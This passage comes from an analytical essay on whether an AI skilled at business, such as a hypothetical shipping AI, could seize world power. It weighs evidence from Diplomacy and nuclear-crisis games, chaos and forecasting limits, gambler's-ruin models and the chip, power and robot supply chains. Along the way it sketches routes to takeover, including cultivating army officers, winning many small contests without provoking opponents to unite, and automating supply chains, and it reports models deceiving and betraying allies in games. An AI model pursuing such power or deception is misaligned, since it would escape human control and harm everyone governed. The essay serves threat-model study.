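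General-purpose models are more relevant, since nobody trains them mainly for this game. In 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, had leading models play Diplomacy against one another. OpenAI's o3 was especially good at deception. It lured Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by offering a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed Opus 4. A year later Opus 5 broke the most truces of any model in the Arena. A model's skill at betrayal and its willingness to betray can evidently change a great deal from one version to the next, and neither follows from how well it does office work.

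Negotiation contests are closer to the shipping AI's daily work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on more than 180,000 bargaining sessions between AI agents that contestants had designed. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones were better at claiming a large share of the gains. Research on human negotiators has found the same patterns, so some lessons from human bargaining carry over to AI. But the worst outcome in any session was failing to reach a deal, and an agent may need quite different methods to persuade an officer who is afraid to join a coup.

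Language models have also been tested in simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each direct eight imaginary countries. All five tended to build up arms and escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had pairs of newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' credibility and sometimes signalled one intention while acting on another. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

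Payne's models understood bluffing and deterrence well enough to use them, which counts against the idea that AI trained for commerce would be helpless in a conflict. But the models played against each other, and one would have come out ahead even if both had played badly. To measure their skill, researchers would have to match them against experienced human strategists. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) took a step in that direction by comparing the decisions of language models with those of 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made many similar choices but differed on some important ones, including how aggressively to act. They did not play against each other, so the study doesn't show which would win.

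### Business people in office

People who believe that business skill carries over to government often vote for executives, and economists and political scientists have studied what happens when these candidates win. Simply comparing places that elected executives with places that didn't would be misleading, because voters may choose business people when the economy is already about to recover, or the places may differ in other ways. Many of these studies therefore use close elections. Places where an executive narrowly won probably had much the same conditions as places where one narrowly lost, so later differences between them are likely to come from who won.

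The political scientist David Szakonyi used this method in *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2018), which examined 2,703 firms in Russia whose directors had stood for regional legislatures. Winning a seat raised the firm's revenue by about 60 per cent and its profitability by about 15 per cent over the director's term, mainly through better access to officials. His *Private Sector Policy Making* (2021) examined how business people govern. They spent more on roads and transport and left health and education spending unchanged. They did not reduce deficits, and they awarded contracts with less competition.

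Szakonyi's directors had learned to turn public office into private profit, which is one way for business skill to carry over into politics. Elsewhere the effects look smaller. *Business as Usual* (Beach and Jones, 2016) found no sign that electing people with business experience to Californian city councils changed city finances or the local economy. Florian Neumeier's *Do Businessmen Make Good Governors?* (2018) found that American states grew somewhat faster and had lower unemployment under governors who had been chief executives. The study compared states with similar measured characteristics, but could not rule out that these governors had happened to take office at favourable times.

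Close elections solve only part of the selection problem, because they show the effect of electing business people who chose to run, and those who run are unusual. Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, in *Businessman Candidates* (2010), argue that business people run for office mostly where institutions are too weak to hold politicians to their promises. Where institutions are stronger, business people can influence politics by paying lobbyists. The best executives may never run, because they have more to lose by leaving their companies. A candidate who owns a construction firm also differs from a schoolteacher in wealth, friends and interests as well as in skill.

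More important for the shipping AI, an elected mayor receives an office, a budget and a staff who must follow lawful instructions. Running a city is closer to running a company than to overthrowing a government. The few business people who have tried force are too unusual to support a general rule. One recent example is Yevgeny Prigozhin, who grew rich from restaurants and catering contracts in Russia and then built up Wagner, a private army. In June 2023 his men occupied a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. He called off the march within a day, in return for a promise that the government would drop the charges against him. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

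Prigozhin's talent for organisation carried over from catering to war well enough for him to raise and supply thousands of fighters. But it did not win over the regular army, and he had no court to appeal to if the government broke its word.

### What would count as evidence of transfer

A better experiment would test the same AI models under different rules. Researchers could start with a simulated company and remove the bounds on business one at a time, for example by letting rivals seize stock, not enforcing contracts, hiding the score until the end, or making one bad decision fatal. If the models that earned most under the ordinary rules also did best without them, premise 3 of the sceptics' argument would look weaker, at least as a claim about learning. If their ranking became almost random, a business record would deserve little weight.

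That would still not show whether business had taught the models anything. Developers could train two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on commercial work and the other on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. If the commercial copy then did better in the lawless version of the game, some of what it learned from business must have carried over. If both did equally well, their skill probably came from general ability they already had. Either result should concern governments, because an AI with enough general ability would be dangerous whether or not it had learned anything from managing ships.

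The contests should include experienced negotiators, soldiers and fraud investigators with good AI tools of their own, because a model that outwits other models may only have found their shared weaknesses. They should also last long enough to strain alliances. Keeping several human partners loyal for months, when each could profit from betrayal and no referee would intervene, would show more relevant skill than winning a hundred quick games by lying.

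If researchers tested fifty excellent AI managers this way and forty-five failed once the rules disappeared, a good business record would clearly be weak grounds for fear. If only two failed, such a record would be a much more serious warning, although winning a simulated struggle would still fall well short of taking over the world.

Testing AIs in simulations assumes that success there predicts success in the real world. Researchers could check this first with shops, where mistakes do little harm. They could give several models real shops of the same kind and see whether the models with higher scores on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, also earn higher profits. If they don't, there would be even less reason to trust the results of a simulated coup.

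## How far greater intelligence improves long-range strategy

A run of Vending-Bench covers one simulated year, and most of a model's decisions affect its balance within days or weeks. A plan to gain world power might take ten years and depend on elections, wars and inventions that nobody can foresee. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would help much with long plans, mainly because of this unpredictability. If they are right, an AI far more intelligent than any statesman would make only slightly better long-range plans.

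AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, links people's chances of resisting an AI takeover to how far human skills are from the best possible performance. Humans might not be at much of a disadvantage against a superintelligent opponent if they are already close to that limit on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, but the disadvantage would be serious if they are far below it on many important skills.

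### Why better measurement adds so little

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose a forecaster begins with an error of size *δ*, which grows exponentially at a rate *λ*. After a time *t* the error is

*δ* × e^(*λt*)

The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size *Δ*, which happens when

*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Here 1/*λ*, the error-growth time, is how long an error takes to become about 2.7 times as large. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can forecast ln(1,000), or about 6.9, error-growth times further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount. If errors in a forecast of freight rates grew 2.7 times as large every month, the first improvement would extend the forecast by about seven months, but the shipping line needs to know whether a new ship will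 earn its cost over many years.

Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern. Forecasters have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, while their computers have become enormously faster.

Seven extra months of foresight could still be a large advantage. If human executives can foresee freight rates three months ahead, an AI with measurement errors a thousand times smaller could foresee them about ten months ahead, and could charter ships long before its rivals saw a reason to. The formula also assumes the forecaster understands how the system works and lacks only precise measurements. People often make bad forecasts because they misunderstand the system, and a more intelligent forecaster might avoid some of those mistakes.

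Economies may not behave like this. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that the systems they have in mind need not be chaotic in the full mathematical sense, but that sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial. Economists have looked for chaos in the output figures of various countries and mostly have not found it, and small differences in those figures tend to fade. Economies remain hard to forecast because new shocks keep arriving, and more precise data does little to predict them. For example, even with perfect data on today's trade, a forecaster could not predict that a ship would block the Suez Canal next spring.

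### Skill and horizon

Barak and Edelman sketch a curve of how much ability it takes to make the best possible forecast at each time horizon. The curve rises at first. Almost anyone can guess tomorrow's freight rate from today's, but a good forecast for next quarter takes more data and skill. Beyond some horizon the curve falls, because even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule that anyone can apply, such as assuming that rates will return to their long-run average.

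They compare this with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless. They think engineers, lawyers and doctors mostly work on time horizons where extra skill helps, while the leaders of companies and countries work on longer ones. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

The curve is a rough sketch that isn't based on measurements, so it can't be used to determine how far ahead a company can usefully plan. A ten-year shipping plan also involves questions that vary widely in difficulty. Shipyards' order books show roughly how many new vessels will arrive over the next few years, but predicting the price of fuel in year eight is close to guesswork. An AI could be much better than its rivals at forecasting things like ship deliveries even if nobody could predict things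 like fuel prices eight years ahead.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one brilliant long-range strategy, while they have to argue that none exists. This is a fair complaint about the essay's title, which rules out a takeover by such a strategy. But the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy before trying it, and in an unpredictable world it might be unable to tell it from hundreds of equally ingenious ones that fail.

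If an AI found a good long-range plan, people might be able to use it too. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which physicists needed several scientific revolutions to discover. However, a business plan may take far longer to check than a calculation.

Barak and Edelman say that researchers could test their argument by training AI models of different sizes on increasingly random tasks and seeing whether the larger models kept their lead. If the lead shrank steadily as the tasks became noisier and longer, that would support the curve. If the lead held, greater intelligence would probably be able to improve strategy more than they think.

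### Whether advantages accumulate

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the essay that the argument misapplies chaos theory. In many systems that stay within a limited range, small errors eventually wipe out all information about the starting point, and the best remaining forecast is a long-run average. For example, the best forecast of rain in London on a particular day next year is based on the average rainfall for that month. Kosoy argued that resources and technology have no comparable limit on the scale that matters here. Both have grown for a long time without settling to an average.

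Barak answered that the future combines a changing trend, which a fairly simple rule describes about as well as anything can, with chaotic variation that amounts to noise over a long period. Complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so most useful long-run predictions come from the simple rule, and a cleverer forecaster gains little by adding to it.

World output offers some support to both of them. Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model with a random element to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE, and most of the estimates fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Output has not settled to an average, and a fairly compact model fits it over twelve thousand years. But the same model implies that output will almost certainly go towards infinity, with 2047 as the median year, which Roodman acknowledges essentially contradicts the laws of physics.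 A rule can therefore fit the past closely and still mislead people about the next few decades. Someone who understood why growth was about to change course would have an advantage over someone who trusted the rule.

Barak's answer also concerns the accuracy of forecasts, but a planner can gain power without accurate ones. Money, computers and loyal allies are useful in almost any future. If one company grows by 15 per cent a year and an equally large rival by 10 per cent, the first will be nearly four times as large as the second after thirty years. Its managers could achieve this by making slightly better decisions each year and reinvesting the proceeds, without correctly predicting any event more than a few months ahead.

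Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at engineering, marketing and other work with quick results. A long series of such results can add up to a commanding position, which weakens the separation between short-term and long-term skill. But other companies would have AI tools too, so the AI's lead would grow only if it used such tools better than its rivals did.

### Planning without a distant forecast

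A captain crossing the Atlantic does not know what the weather will be in the second week, but checks the ship's position every few hours and corrects the course. Each forecast has to last only until the next correction. Similarly, under the earlier formula, an AI that revises its plan every week needs its errors to stay small for only a week, even if the whole plan takes ten years.

Revising a plan helps only until the planner takes a step it can't undo. The shipping line can move a vessel to another route within days, but it can't return twenty ships it has already ordered. An AI could spend years cultivating army officers and adjusting its approach to each of them, but it couldn't take back a request to arrest the government. Its human opponents could revise their plans too, so the AI would gain an advantage only if it won somewhat more than its share of the small contests along the way.

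A standard problem in probability, the *gambler's ruin*, shows how much such an advantage can be worth. An agent begins with 10 of the 100 units of power in the world. In each contest it either wins one unit from everyone else or loses one to them, and the contests continue until it has everything or nothing. If it wins each contest with probability *p*, its chance of ending with everything is

(1 − *r*^10) ÷ (1 − *r*^100), where *r* = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

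When *p* is exactly one half, the formula breaks down and the chance is simply 10 in 100.

| Chance of winning each contest | Chance of ending with everything |
|---|---|
| 49 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 51 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

An agent that wins 55 per cent of many small contests will probably end up with all the power, even if it starts with a tenth of it and can't foresee the result of any single contest. If one all-or-nothing contest decided the outcome, the same advantage would give it only a 55 per cent chance. Small advantages therefore matter most when an agent can use them many times and survive its losses.

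The result depends heavily on assuming that each contest is small and separate. In practice, losing one contest may mean losing several others, as when a bank withdraws its loans and suppliers then demand cash. If the agent had to stake all ten of its units each time, its chance of ending with everything would fall from 87 to 21 per cent.

Opponents may also unite against an agent that is winning. Suppose the agent wins 55 per cent of contests while it holds fewer than 20 units, but only 45 per cent once it holds 20 or more, because the others have begun to cooperate. Its chance of ending with all the units is then about 1 in 240,000. The original version of the game lasts about 770 contests on average, or nearly fifteen years at one contest a week. That would give the others plenty of time to notice, and governments could change the rules or stop the game.

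A slight advantage can add up over many small contests, and business is much more like a series of small contests than a takeover is. A shipping line makes thousands of decisions about prices, routes and repairs, and can recover from most of its mistakes. An AI that made each decision slightly better than its competitors did could build a spectacular ten-year record. That record would not show that the AI could win a few large contests against opponents who had united to stop it. An AI that gained influence through ordinary commerce, and gave others no reason to unite, would keep more of the benefit of many small contests.

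### How clever chief executives are

Barak and Edelman also argue from the test scores of people who do these jobs. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, and researchers have compared the scores of men who later entered different occupations. The scores run from 1 to 9, average about 5, and have a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings in kronor |
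|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |

Chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on average in tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. They consider it possible but unlikely that companies would do better with cleverer leaders, given how much companies already pay their executives.

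One would also expect these scores if intelligence were one of many useful qualities. Suppose that boards look for twelve traits, such as intelligence, stamina and charm, which count equally and vary independently. The standard deviation of their sum is √12, or about 3.46, times that of a single trait. A candidate three standard deviations above the mean on the sum is therefore, on average, 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each trait (3 × 3.46 / 12). That candidate would be about one in a thousand overall but less intelligent than the average doctor.

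Twelve traits is a convenient assumption that matches the data, but nobody knows how many traits boards weigh. The example still shows that an average of 0.85 is compatible with a small, real benefit from intelligence at every level. In this model, a candidate who was average in eleven traits and eleven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would beat the typical executive. No human has ever been that far above the mean, so the Swedish data can't show whether the benefit continues that far.

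*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) has more detailed data on 1.3 million Swedish men who took the tests at 18, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with more than 10 billion kronor in assets scored above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, and above 92 per cent in a psychologist's interview that assessed qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. Chief executives of companies this large averaged 7.16 on the cognitive test, slightly below the doctors' 7.49.

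Adams and colleagues found that executives' pay rose fairly steadily with cognitive ability, even among the top 4 per cent of men. This is some evidence against sharply diminishing returns to intelligence in leadership, which might have made pay level off among the cleverest executives. However, much of the relationship arose because abler men ran larger companies, and pay is only a rough measure of how well somebody plans.

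Cognitive ability, the interview score and height together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in executives' pay, and almost none of the differences in management style, such as how much a company borrowed or paid out in dividends. Companies whose executives had higher cognitive scores had slightly lower operating returns, perhaps because struggling companies look harder for able managers. For every chief executive of a very large company, more than a hundred men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the typical chief executive of such a company. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, early connections and luck may explain some of what these traits do not.

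These findings are better evidence about who reaches the top than about who plans well after getting there. The occupations also probably don't divide neatly by how far ahead people plan. Another reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter. If scientists often plan over decades and executives over months, comparing their test scores reveals little about how much intelligence helps with long-range planning.

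### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tournaments measure one part of strategy more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people. Researchers can test this by giving both the same kind of questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have read the answers during training.

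The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Leading models had already passed the general public. A straight-line projection had the leading models matching the superforecasters around November 2026.

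The prediction therefore held in late 2025, but those scores are too old to show whether it still does, because GPT-4.5 came out before every model that has led Vending-Bench 2 since November 2025. Even if a newer model has matched the superforecasters, that would not refute the prediction, which is only that AI will not become meaningfully better than they are.

No one knows how much better any forecaster could become. If every question concerned an event with a true 9 per cent chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082, so superforecasters would already be doing about as well as possible. But if someone with more insight could have predicted most of the answers almost with certainty, forecasts could still improve a lot. ForecastBench began in 2024, so its October 2025 scores cover only questions settled within little more than a year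 and are weak evidence about ten-year plans.

Forecasting is also easier to test than strategy, because forecasters answer questions that someone else has chosen. Strategists have to decide which questions matter and then act on the answers. An AI that forecast only as well as the best humans might still plan better than they do if it could compare thousands of options within hours, or worse if it asked the wrong questions.

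### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours.

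The second figure is much less certain than the first. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Most of the tasks involve software and have results that METR can check, and no opponent tries to make the model fail.

A person's working year is about 2,000 hours, so the 16-hour estimate would have to double seven more times to reach it. The estimate doubled four times in the roughly thirteen months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. At that pace, it would reach a working year in about two more years. Nobody has shown that the pace will last that long or that it applies to work outside software.

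The time a task takes is also different from the time it takes to see the results. A programmer may need 16 hours to repair a program and then find out within a minute whether the repair works. Deciding to order new ships may take an afternoon, but it may be a decade before anyone can tell whether the decision was right. METR's estimates show that AI can keep working towards a goal for much longer than it could in early 2025. Any long plan would require this ability, but the estimates do not show that AI chooses better than people when the results arrive years later.

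Succeeding half the time would also be too little for a plan with many essential steps. With one attempt at each of ten 16-hour tasks, the AI would have about a one in a thousand chance of completing them all. It could do far better if it had time to check its work and try again. Most business tasks allow a second attempt, but some steps in a takeover, such as detaining a cabinet, probably would not.

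## What a takeover would need from machines, energy and supply chains

However well an AI plans, it runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and repairs. The shipping AI pays for these with the company's money. It rents servers, their owner buys power from a utility, and a technician replaces failed parts. An AI that held world power would need the same things without interruption. It would also need new chips as the old ones wore out, transport to deliver them, and enough force to stop opponents from cutting off its supplies.

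The AI would need either the cooperation of the people who work at power stations, ports and chip plants, or machines of its own that could do all their work. If it needed people for only a few jobs, such as servicing the equipment in a chip plant, it would have fewer people to win over, but each of them could do it more harm by walking out.

### Why a conflict would end the buying

A shipping line doesn't need to know how to build an electrical transformer, because it can order one. The manufacturer delivers it because the shipping line will pay and the sale is legal. In an open conflict, governments could freeze the AI's accounts and make supplying it a crime.

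Something similar happened to the Chinese chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies in October 2022. The United States restricted help for China's advanced chip plants, and within days American equipment companies withdrew their engineers from the company. It delayed its expansion but kept making chips, and later bought more equipment from Chinese suppliers. It had thousands of its own engineers and the support of a powerful government. An AI in conflict with most governments would have neither, unless some country took its side.

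Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could buy what it needed even before a conflict. In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, he imagined an AI that wanted to build an army of robots and had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers. Most rich countries require a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. The AI would have to build a port and an airport first if it chose a remote island, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy weapons.

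His objection is strongest for weapons. Power stations, computers and warehouse robots have ordinary uses, so a shipping line could buy them without surprising anyone. Even with weapons, small workshops can produce more force than he suggests. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, note that makers of small piloted drones for the war in Ukraine started in artisan workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year. But those makers sold to governments and did not have to hide from the police.

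### The chip supply chain

Advanced chips would probably be the hardest of these supplies for an AI to make for itself, because each stage of production depends on a few companies.

| Stage | Main companies | Main places |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips, and the software for doing so | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka | Japan |
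| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany |
| Making the chips | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States, Taiwan, Japan |
| Packaging chips and assembling servers | TSMC, Foxconn, Quanta | Mostly Taiwan, China and Mexico |

ASML is the only company that sells machines that can print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from many suppliers. TSMC uses these machines to make about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. Its plants take about three months to put a silicon wafer through more than a thousand steps.

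New chip plants take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Construction is faster in Taiwan, but a new plant anywhere needs ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals. China has spent more than a decade and enormous sums trying to build the whole chain at home. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had a prototype of a machine like ASML's, which had not yet produced a working chip. An AI might learn faster than those engineers, but it would probably start with less equipment and face more opposition.

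An AI cut off from new chips would not stop at once, because chips last for years. In 2024 Meta published figures for a training run that used 16,384 AI chips for 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted it about 220 times. If every fault had ruined a chip, which is too pessimistic, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year. The share still working after *t* years would then be

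0.91^*t*

Half of the chips would still work after about seven years. An AI with a large stock of chips might therefore have several years to build its own supply chain. Meanwhile, its opponents would be making better chips if they still held the chip factories.

### Electricity and repairs

Electricity would run out much sooner. Data centres usually keep enough fuel to run their backup generators for several hours to a few days. After that, they need grid power or a fuel delivery.

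Servers can run for a long time without anyone touching them. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. When engineers raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. But a cable from the shore had supplied their electricity throughout. The cylinder was also far smaller than the data centres that run leading AI models, which need large cooling systems with pumps, valves and filters.

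Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without staff. Automatic controls balance supply and demand from second to second, but people deliver fuel, repair lines and handle unusual faults. Coal plants need regular deliveries and nuclear plants need trained operators, whereas solar panels can work for decades with little attention. Even if the panels kept working, a fault could spread across the whole system. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and crews and control rooms had restored most of the supply by the next morning. Without those workers, the same fault could have left an AI's computers without power indefinitely. Replacing a large transformer often takes two years or more, even in peacetime.

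An AI with its own solar panels and batteries would depend less on the grid, but it would still need something that could climb a mast after a storm or replace a burnt-out cable, and for now people usually do that work.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Companies already make tens of millions of robots a year. Most are vacuum cleaners and drones.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
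|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |

These estimates come from Denain and Rivière, who warn against relying on the trend for humanoids. Output is easier to double when it is tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because few of the machines can do much useful work. If production kept doubling every six months, companies would make about 64,000 humanoids in 2026, but not all of them would necessarily be able to do a repair crew's work.

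Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Language models can also control robot arms and fly drones. Lee once wrote that few if any robots had the agility to mend overhead power lines, replace failing servers or drive delivery trucks. Since then, driverless taxis have begun carrying passengers in several American cities, but robots still do very little of the repair work.

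Robots do better in factories designed around them. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run a plant where robots can build other robots for up to 30 days without staff. People still supply the parts, maintain the machines and fix any faults.

Binder argues that control limits robots more than hardware does. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine with a skilled operator can do delicate work. If an AI could operate machines as well as a skilled person, many existing ones would become more useful almost at once. There are still far too few of them to run the chip industry and the grid, so a takeover would also depend on how fast factories could make more.

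### How fast robots could multiply

Suppose 100,000 robots could do most manual work, including building more robots. The number of doublings needed to reach one billion is

log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 13.3

A robot running around the clock would work about as many hours as four full-time employees, so a billion robots could do as much work as everyone now employed in the world. Nobody knows how much labour an AI would need to be self-sufficient, but it might be far less than that, because the AI would not need farms, schools or hospitals for itself. If it needed the work of 10 million people, 2.5 million robots could supply it, and a stock of about 100,000 robots would reach that number after 4.6 doublings.

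| Time for each doubling | Years to 2.5 million robots | Years to one billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.3 | 26.6 |
| 1 year | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 3.3 |

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described how such growth might begin. They argue that AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that with present-day physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living cells do. This last estimate is the most speculative, since nobody has built such machines.

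Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to fall as manufacturers gain experience. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, reaching a billion robots would take about 7.5 years instead of 13.3. An AI might also learn more than people do from each robot it built. But learning ten times as much per robot would give it only a one-time lead of about 3.3 doublings of production.

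Binder reaches a similar figure by applying input-output analysis to American government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and John von Neumann later showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could expand.

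A simplified formula helps to explain why that is so much faster than today's growth. Let *s* be the share of output that an economy reinvests, *y* the yearly output from each dollar's worth of buildings and machines, and *d* the share of them that wears out each year. The growth rate is then

*s* × *y* − *d*

With *s* at 0.2, *y* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.055, which are rough figures for a rich country, output grows by 2.5 per cent a year and doubles in 28 years. If the economy reinvested all its output, it would grow by 34.5 per cent a year and double in two years. Today there would be too few workers to staff most of the extra factories, but robots would remove that limit. Binder's doubling time is even shorter, probably in part because an economy of machines would have less of its wealth in homes and shops.

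He expects growth to start more slowly than this, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. He thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Minerals would be a smaller problem, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Growth could also continue if machines were unable to do a few jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it.

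Denain and Rivière are more cautious, partly because they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. They also count the components humanoids need, such as reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A simple humanoid needs six, so even if no other industry bought any, there would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers can expand production, since reducers require far less precision than chips. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

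If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At a constant 10 million a year, making a billion would take a century. That rate would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and up to 120,000 workers. If each robot could replace one worker, less than a week's production could replace them all. Parts would then limit production more than assembly workers would.

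War production also suggests that money and urgency do not remove every delay. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry, despite enormous government spending.

The chip supply chain is another reason to doubt the shortest timelines. Input-output tables record how much one industry spends on another's products, and chips are a small part of that spending. The tables do not show that a single company makes an essential machine, or how long its engineers took to learn to build it. Binder's calculation is good evidence that automated industry could grow very fast once every part of it existed, but much weaker evidence about how long the missing parts would take to build.

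### Who would build the robots

An AI would not have to build all this in secret. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked day and night and could do the work of an employee who costs $30 an hour. The shipping line and its rivals would want such robots for their cranes and engine rooms. Companies might therefore make AI self-sufficient just by automating one another's suppliers, as they do in Critch's story of the production web. Lee's objection about suspicious factories would then be weak, because the factories would be legal and their owners would have no reason to hide them.

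The same industry could also produce weapons. If output doubled every year, an automated economy with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder thinks it could outproduce that rival in every kind of weapon. But this advantage would go to whoever controlled the factories, which at first would be a government or a company's owners.

Binder doubts that bans would stop the spread of robots, because a country that allowed them would soon be vastly richer than one that banned them. One of Lee's readers proposed a narrower rule, under which people could control repair robots only on site, not over the internet, with one operator for up to ten robots. Another replied that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot had a wireless connection, and could more easily check for human-level dexterity. Either rule would keep people in the chain of repairs, though the economic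 cost would grow as robots improved.

### Experiments that take time

An AI could also try to invent a way round these shortages, such as a chip that can be made without an ultraviolet machine, but it would then have to find out whether the invention worked. In Understanding AI's discussion of his article, Lee gave the example of a rocket. A million AI systems thinking a hundred times faster than people could design one very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

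Simulation can replace only some of the tests. A molecule of caffeine has 102 electrons. Storing their exact joint state, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, would take far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and often learn how accurate an approximation is only by comparing it with an experiment. Lee adds that a supplier may send a part that doesn't match its specification, and then even a perfect simulation of the design would not predict how the real rocket behaved.

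The commenters who disagreed with him argued that engineers know enough from earlier buildings and tests to get a new skyscraper right the first time. An AI could learn from the same records. It could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of its opponents, and it could run many of them at once.

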